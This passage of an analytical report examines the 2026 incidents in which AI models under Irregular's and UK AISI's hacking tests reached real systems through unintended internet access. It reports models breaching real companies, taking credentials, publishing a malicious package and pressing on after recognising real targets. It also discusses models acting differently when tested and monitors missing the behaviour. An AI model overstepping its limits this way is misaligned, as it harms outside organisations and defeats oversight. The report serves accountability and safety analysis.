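Yet Irregular had recently helped test Anthropic's models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model had all reached real systems from Irregular's test environments. Anthropic had stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, so Irregular may never have tested Mythos 5.1. Or Irregular may have tested it and Anthropic didn't publish the results.

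The card does show that a lab can be specific about a contractor's work. Anthropic reports that Trajectory Labs spent roughly 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and sent more than 6,500 requests. It also explains how the testers got their partial successes, all of which relied on a second, weaker model. These details let a reader judge how hard the testers tried.

Anthropic gives METR even more space, quoting its findings on Mythos 5.1 at length, including some that are awkward for Anthropic. For example, METR suspects that Anthropic's staff had overestimated how much an earlier model sped up their work. METR also says that it relied partly on a source it can't disclose, and that it wasn't checking whether Anthropic had complied with its own policies.

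METR went further in its separately published review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. It saw an unredacted copy, described what Anthropic planned to redact from the public version, and reviewed two drafts, dated 11 February and 3 March 2026. It published both reviews, with an appendix explaining its process and how the reviews differed, and recommended the first because it covered the report as METR originally received it.

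METR's main disagreement was about Anthropic's alignment tests. It thought the model might behave better when it recognised a test, and pointed to some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed. It added that it would have been less confident that the risk of catastrophe was very low if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

Irregular runs hacking challenges rather than reviewing a company's argument, so it has less reason to write at this length. But hacking tests don't prevent a tester from publishing a statement of what it received, what the lab changed and where the two disagreed. The o3 and Astra cards contain no such statement from Irregular.

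### Do the faulty environments affect published scores?

The test-environment failures of 2026 are a further problem, because a success rate measures skill only if the test works. In two of Anthropic's three incidents, Claude had trouble reaching the simulated target before it looked elsewhere. A model that can't reach the target can't retrieve the flag, so a broken test can lower its score even if it has the skill to pass.

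An unintended internet connection could raise a model's score by letting it find useful tools or a published solution, or lower the score by leading it to waste attempts on the wrong systems. A real company's website wouldn't contain the flag, so a model that broke into one would presumably have failed the challenge and received a low score despite doing something dangerous.

The effect on published averages may be small, since Anthropic found intrusions in only six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed. But that figure isn't an error rate for Irregular's scores, because the review also covered other tests and the six exclude runs in which a model used the internet harmlessly or failed because its target was unreachable.

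According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, Irregular said the activity came "from a single evaluation scenario". If only one of the 22 Atomic Challenges in a set had an unreachable target, that could lower a model's average by at most about 4.5 percentage points. But Anthropic described three different fictional scenarios, so more than one challenge may have been affected.

Readers also can't easily tell which scores to worry about. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) dates the incidents to May, while Anthropic dates its earliest to April. Neither Anthropic's disclosure nor OpenAI's of 4 August (OpenAI, 2026) gives the date the faulty connection first opened. OpenAI didn't name the models involved in the Irregular incident, so readers can't match it to a system card.

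No lab is known to have corrected a score from Irregular's tests. The disclosures from Anthropic and OpenAI don't cover published scores. On 22 September, OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a health benchmark, because of a misconfigured test, but the system card's change log, which runs to 29 September, has no entry about Irregular.

In its August risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incident disclosures. The change reflects how models behaved during the tests and does not settle whether the scores were right.

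The Astra results are probably safer from this fault because, according to OpenAI's card, Irregular "reported conducting evaluations in sandboxed environments without public internet access". OpenAI doesn't mention checking this claim. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol also depends on when and where Irregular tested Sol, which neither account makes clear.

Irregular or its clients could check old scores if the records survive. They could count the runs with an unreachable target or an internet connection, remove them and publish the new averages without releasing any tasks. CAISI recommends that evaluators read the transcripts of test runs, partly because these can reveal faults in the tools or tasks.

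### What commentators have said

Most of the criticism is about outside testing in general. The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) argues that frontier AI is exposing the limits of today's testing systems. OpenAI's summary of METR's work on o3 warns more specifically that tests of a fully trained model support only limited assurances about safety, partly because a model might hide what it can do. Better disclosure of Irregular's results wouldn't solve that problem.

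Alan Woodward, a computer science professor at the University of Surrey, told The Record that Irregular's statement on the 2026 incidents wasn't what he thought of as a technical report and had "a lot of marketing spin in there". Irregular's articles on its test results can be promotional too. *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* and the company's article on Astra both thank OpenAI, in almost the same words, for its commitment to testing and security.

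## The 2026 test-environment failures and the criticism that followed

In the first half of 2026, some of Irregular's test environments were connected to the internet, although its client labs believed the environments were sealed off. Anthropic had told Claude in prompts that it was in a simulation without internet access, and OpenAI's models started with the same false information. A model that got online therefore had some reason to treat whatever it found there as part of the exercise.

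One fictional target also shared its name with a real domain. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published on 14 August, describes the exercise as a test of whether a model could help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company access sensitive data. Irregular usually checks that an invented name doesn't belong to a real company or website, but it missed this one. The real site had weak security, and models from several client labs broke into it.

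The shared name explains only part of the damage. In another of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package to a public software registry, and 15 real systems ran it. In a third, a research model that couldn't reach its simulated target scanned about 9,000 others and broke into an unrelated company's application. All three incidents depended on the open connection.

### Who disclosed what, and when

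Anthropic found the problem by reviewing its old test runs. It began the review on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed a separate breach of the AI platform Hugging Face, and had identified three incidents by the next day. The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* reported that Meta confirmed its own case in the first week of August, and Effort dates the first report of Meta's statement to 6 August. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reported that Google confirmed three incidents only after The Wall Street Journal had revealed them. Gemini reportedly took no information from the three companies (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*).

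| Date (2026) | Developer | What it disclosed | Effects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 July | Anthropic | Three incidents in six runs, out of 141,006 reviewed; the earliest in April | Three organisations breached, with stolen credentials and access to real data |
| 4 August | OpenAI | One incident; no date or number of runs | One real website breached, with credentials found and used |
| About 6 August | Meta | One incident | One company breached |
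| 9 September | Anthropic | A fourth incident, from January, making seven runs in all | More outside systems breached |
| 18 September | Google | Three incidents in May | Three companies' systems breached |

Anthropic also reported more damage over time. In July it wrote that Claude Opus 4.7 had reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. In September it added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

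The January incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's first search relied on an AI agent and missed the incident, which the company came across in August while gathering transcripts for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found nothing else as serious. OpenAI's disclosure is a weaker check on Irregular because it relies on Irregular's own investigation for some of the most important facts.

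Press accounts of the timeline differ from the developers' accounts. Constantin wrote in The Next Web that the incidents happened in May and that Irregular told the four labs about them in late July. May is correct for Google, but Anthropic's incidents began in January. Anthropic also learned of the problem before Irregular did and alerted the firm on 27 July. Irregular then told OpenAI on 29 July. Sabin quotes Irregular as saying only that all "relevant labs were notified in late July", which fits this order of events. Constantin also wrote that OpenAI blamed a "misunderstanding" with Irregular, but that was Anthropic's explanation, and OpenAI wrote only of a misconfiguration.

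Irregular quickly passed the warning on to OpenAI, but it had not noticed the fault on its own in the roughly six months since the first known intrusion.

The total number of victims is still uncertain. The disclosures add up to eight organisations before the January incident, but this probably counts the site with the shared name more than once.

### Did Irregular neglect the basics?

Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy said in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) that preventing a model from getting online during a test is one of the "basic control measures". Irregular answered that the incidents involved no sandbox escape (a model breaking out of a sealed environment) and no sophisticated hacking, and that no issues remained open. This answer is mostly true, though The Record pointed out that it fits badly with the lengths Mythos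 5 went to. It is also a weak defence, because the containment was worse if the models could get out without special skill.

Irregular made a fuller case in its August report. It said it typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations. The incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of turns into a run. It added that ordinary monitoring tools flag nearly everything in the logs of a hacking test, because the test is designed to produce attacks.

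That explains why nobody spotted the intrusions by reading logs. But in a network meant to be sealed, any traffic to the outside is a warning sign, whatever the model is trying to do, so an alarm for it wouldn't have to distinguish permitted attacks from forbidden ones.

The argument is weaker if some of these tests normally used the internet. Sabin describes the evaluations as "typically internet-enabled" and cites a source who said Irregular and the labs weren't fully aligned on procedures and safeguards. Irregular argues that controlled internet access is sometimes critical because real attackers use the internet, but it told The Wall Street Journal that the access in Google's case was unintentional. Perhaps one company considered an open connection normal and the other considered it a fault, which would fit Anthropic's description of a misunderstanding but would also mean the two hadn't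 agreed on the test's most important safety condition.

Matt Fredrikson, who runs Gray Swan, another company that tests models before release, was more forgiving. He told Semafor that an evaluator could follow every existing best practice and still "probably need new best practices". This may well be true of the strongest models, but it doesn't excuse Irregular, which didn't follow existing practices. Irregular more or less concedes this, writing that better use of existing safeguards could prevent most such incidents.

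### The missing count and the August report

In early August, The Record asked Irregular whether the fault had affected any clients besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. A spokesperson replied that the investigation was continuing and that the company couldn't give further details. The fault had also affected Google. Irregular may have owed Google confidentiality, and would have had difficulty answering honestly without revealing that a fourth client was affected.

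Irregular's report of 14 August is harder to excuse. Its summary says that Irregular waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", yet Google didn't confirm its incidents for another five weeks. Irregular later said that the relevant labs had known since late July. The report's main text is more carefully worded and mentions only "some of the relevant parties".

The report drew harsh criticism in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem*. Irregular gave no total, using phrases like "a handful", and argued that the disclosures were "not materially separate incidents" because they shared a cause. Alan Woodward, a professor at the University of Surrey, complained of marketing spin and replied that a shared cause doesn't make several incidents into one. He also thought Irregular contradicted itself by saying that internet access was behind many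 incidents at multiple organisations.

Woodward is right about the count, because three systems were breached and each breach is a separate problem for the system's owner, even if one mistake caused them all. The supposed contradiction is less convincing, because Irregular could have been referring to incidents outside its own tests, including one at UK AISI.

Woodward also found three different explanations for the shared name. Irregular blamed human oversight, said the real domain wasn't widely known, and warned that new domains can appear after a test is written. These imply, respectively, a failure of process, an unavoidable limit and bad timing. Woodward argued that only one can be the actual cause, and that Irregular's plan to keep rechecking names directly addresses only the last. But Irregular's account of this case suggests that the domain already existed and its staff missed it.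 Rechecking could also catch that kind of error if the second check is better than the first.

Zack Korman, who runs the cybersecurity company Embroidery, called the report embarrassing and "full of excuses". Justin Elze, chief technology officer of the consultancy TrustedSec, thought Irregular should have solved its monitoring problem before selling its services. Irregular had written that manual review was necessary but not sufficient, because there was too much traffic. One of its main fixes is much more manual review, and it also wants better monitoring tools. The report gives no dates for the fixes and no way for outsiders to check them, which was Woodward's most serious complaint.

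Irregular didn't answer The Record's questions about the report. The Record wrote that Irregular didn't say whether it had notified affected third parties, which seems unfair because Irregular states twice in the report that they had been notified. Either The Record missed these statements or Irregular added them later.

### How UK AISI handled its own incident

UK AISI had a similar problem at almost the same time. From 25 to 28 July 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during its hacking tests. Unlike Irregular, AISI had deliberately connected the models to the internet. Its *Incident Report* explains that AISI tests models under permissive conditions to find out what they could do in the wrong hands.

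UK AISI's monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and its staff contained the activity within about an hour. They published a technical report on 4 August. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* gives the main counts, and the law firm Pinsent Masons describes a 35-page document with five possible contributing factors.

| | UK AISI | Irregular |
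| --- | --- | --- |
| Time from learning of the problem to its own report | 7 days | 18 days |
| Affected runs | 10 of 122 | "A handful"; fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations |
| Actions taken | 19: Mythos 5 took 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol took 2 | No count |
| Models | Named | Not named |
| Explanation | Five possible factors, including its own set-up | Internet access controls and a missed name |
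| Harm | None known | Credentials taken and a production database reached |
| Independent review | Promised | None announced |

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of 43 runs with Mythos 5 were affected. This agrees with UK AISI's total of ten if both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from a single run.

UK AISI was in an easier position because it had less harm to disclose and doesn't depend on developers for income. But like Irregular, it was testing other companies' models, and it still named them. Irregular could have published the number of affected runs, the dates and the number of victims without naming any clients.

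UK AISI was candid about its test, but the test was still unsafe. It told the models which simulated networks they could attack and put several systems off limits, but didn't explain how they were allowed to use the internet. Willison (2026) quotes UK AISI's finding that the attempts against real targets failed, so the lack of known harm may be partly due to luck.

### Human error or misaligned models?

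Effort puts all the responsibility on Irregular and Anthropic, which gave the models internet access, told them to attack, and didn't tell them which systems were off limits. Kerns also thought the details of Google's case pointed to human error.

Anthropic's first explanation was fairly close to this. On 30 July it called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment, meaning that the fault was mainly in the test set-up, not the model's behaviour. It took the models' written reasoning, which kept referring to a simulation, as good evidence of what they believed. It was also encouraged that the newest of the three models had stopped once it realised its target was real.

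On 9 September Anthropic partly retracted this, writing that it shouldn't have made such strong claims based on what Claude said it believed. It now described two faults in the models, biased reasoning (reading the evidence selectively to justify carrying on) and recklessness (tending to keep working at the task even when this could cause harm).

Anthropic's best evidence comes from rerunning the models from points partway through the original transcripts, with some of the details changed:

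- Mythos 5 kept attacking when Anthropic made it clearer that the environment was real, although it admitted more often that it might do harm. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model, shown the same outputs without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognise a real system.
- Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was fair game because of the shared name. Clues that nobody had authorised the attack made it go ahead much less often.
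- The research model had stopped by itself, but in most reruns it carried on. The result that encouraged Anthropic in July may have been luck.

*Effort* relies on one of these experiments, in which Mythos 5's use of its original route of attack fell to zero percent, and concludes that none of the models went rogue. Anthropic agrees if "rogue" means that a model pursued its own goals. It found no such goals, no coordination between models and no attempt to hide evidence. But *Effort* omits the weaker hints that failed to stop Mythos 5. A model that attacks a company it knows to be real has also done something wrong, even if its instructions were bad.

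The UK AISI tests make it harder to attribute all the failures to the false prompt. The testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and it still went beyond the exercise in about a fifth of its runs.

The models also behaved differently. According to Sabin, Gemini stopped as soon as it identified the companies it had reached as real. In Anthropic's simulated version of the package incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. These differences suggest that the set-up was not the whole explanation, though Anthropic is cautious about how well its simulations predict real-world behaviour.

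Irregular still seems most responsible for the intrusions happening at all. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have occurred in a properly isolated environment. But Anthropic wrote the prompts that wrongly told Claude it was offline, and neither company checked the connection or watched the runs closely enough. The runs lasted 10 to 34 hours, so both companies had plenty of time to step in. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, and that its security work in the spring had overlooked evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all".

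### What changed afterwards

Irregular disabled the affected test and, according to Semafor's source, cut off internet access for every model it tests until it has a new way to contain them. It also promised to have a team challenge its security assumptions and to use a clearer process for agreeing each test's set-up with clients. UK AISI no longer gives models internet access by default.

Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models, then resumed them by 31 August under new rules. They apply to organisations that run such models with reduced cyber safeguards, and most of them correspond to something that went wrong in Irregular's tests:

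| Anthropic's rule | What went wrong before |
| --- | --- |
| No internet by default, with a check before every evaluation | Nobody had verified that the environment was sealed |
| Have the model probe the environment for ways out, under close supervision | The open connection went unnoticed |
| Confirm that the challenge can be solved | Some models couldn't reach their simulated target and looked elsewhere |
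| State what is off limits, as an instruction | The prompts set no limits and wrongly described the environment as offline |
| Monitor in real time and end any run that goes out of bounds | Staff found the intrusions weeks or months later |

The rule about instructions takes little effort to follow and is probably useful. A model told "You do not have internet access" has a reason to think any connection it discovers is fake, while "You should not access the internet" still makes sense if it finds one. Monitoring is harder. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in these incidents, but a separate monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led that monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

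Anthropic announced on 9 September that METR had agreed to investigate all four of Anthropic's incidents. The agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. Anthropic doesn't mention access to Irregular's staff or systems, so METR may not be able to find out how the connection came to be open.

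METR's reviews of Anthropic's August risk report are separate from this investigation. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed the review published in October.

The client labs were gentle with Irregular. Anthropic thanked the firm and looked forward to their "joint work on security", and Irregular said much the same in Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). OpenAI said it would continue the partnership, and a month later it published Irregular's results on GPT-6 Astra. Google's head of security engineering, Heather Adkins, said her team had worked with its "training partner" on changes to the tests. The labs may have few alternatives for this kind of testing, and blaming Irregular loudly would have drawn attention to their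 own failure to check its work.

Irregular also promised a white paper on how to run hacking tests safely, including when to allow internet access, but set no publication date. OpenAI planned to contribute.

When The Record looked into the legal position in August, neither Irregular nor its clients would say whether they had told regulators or whether any victim was considering legal action. Effort argues that the conduct could fall under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking law, but acknowledges that felony charges would need proof of damage and intent. Intent would be hard to show if, as both companies maintain, nobody knew the connection was open.
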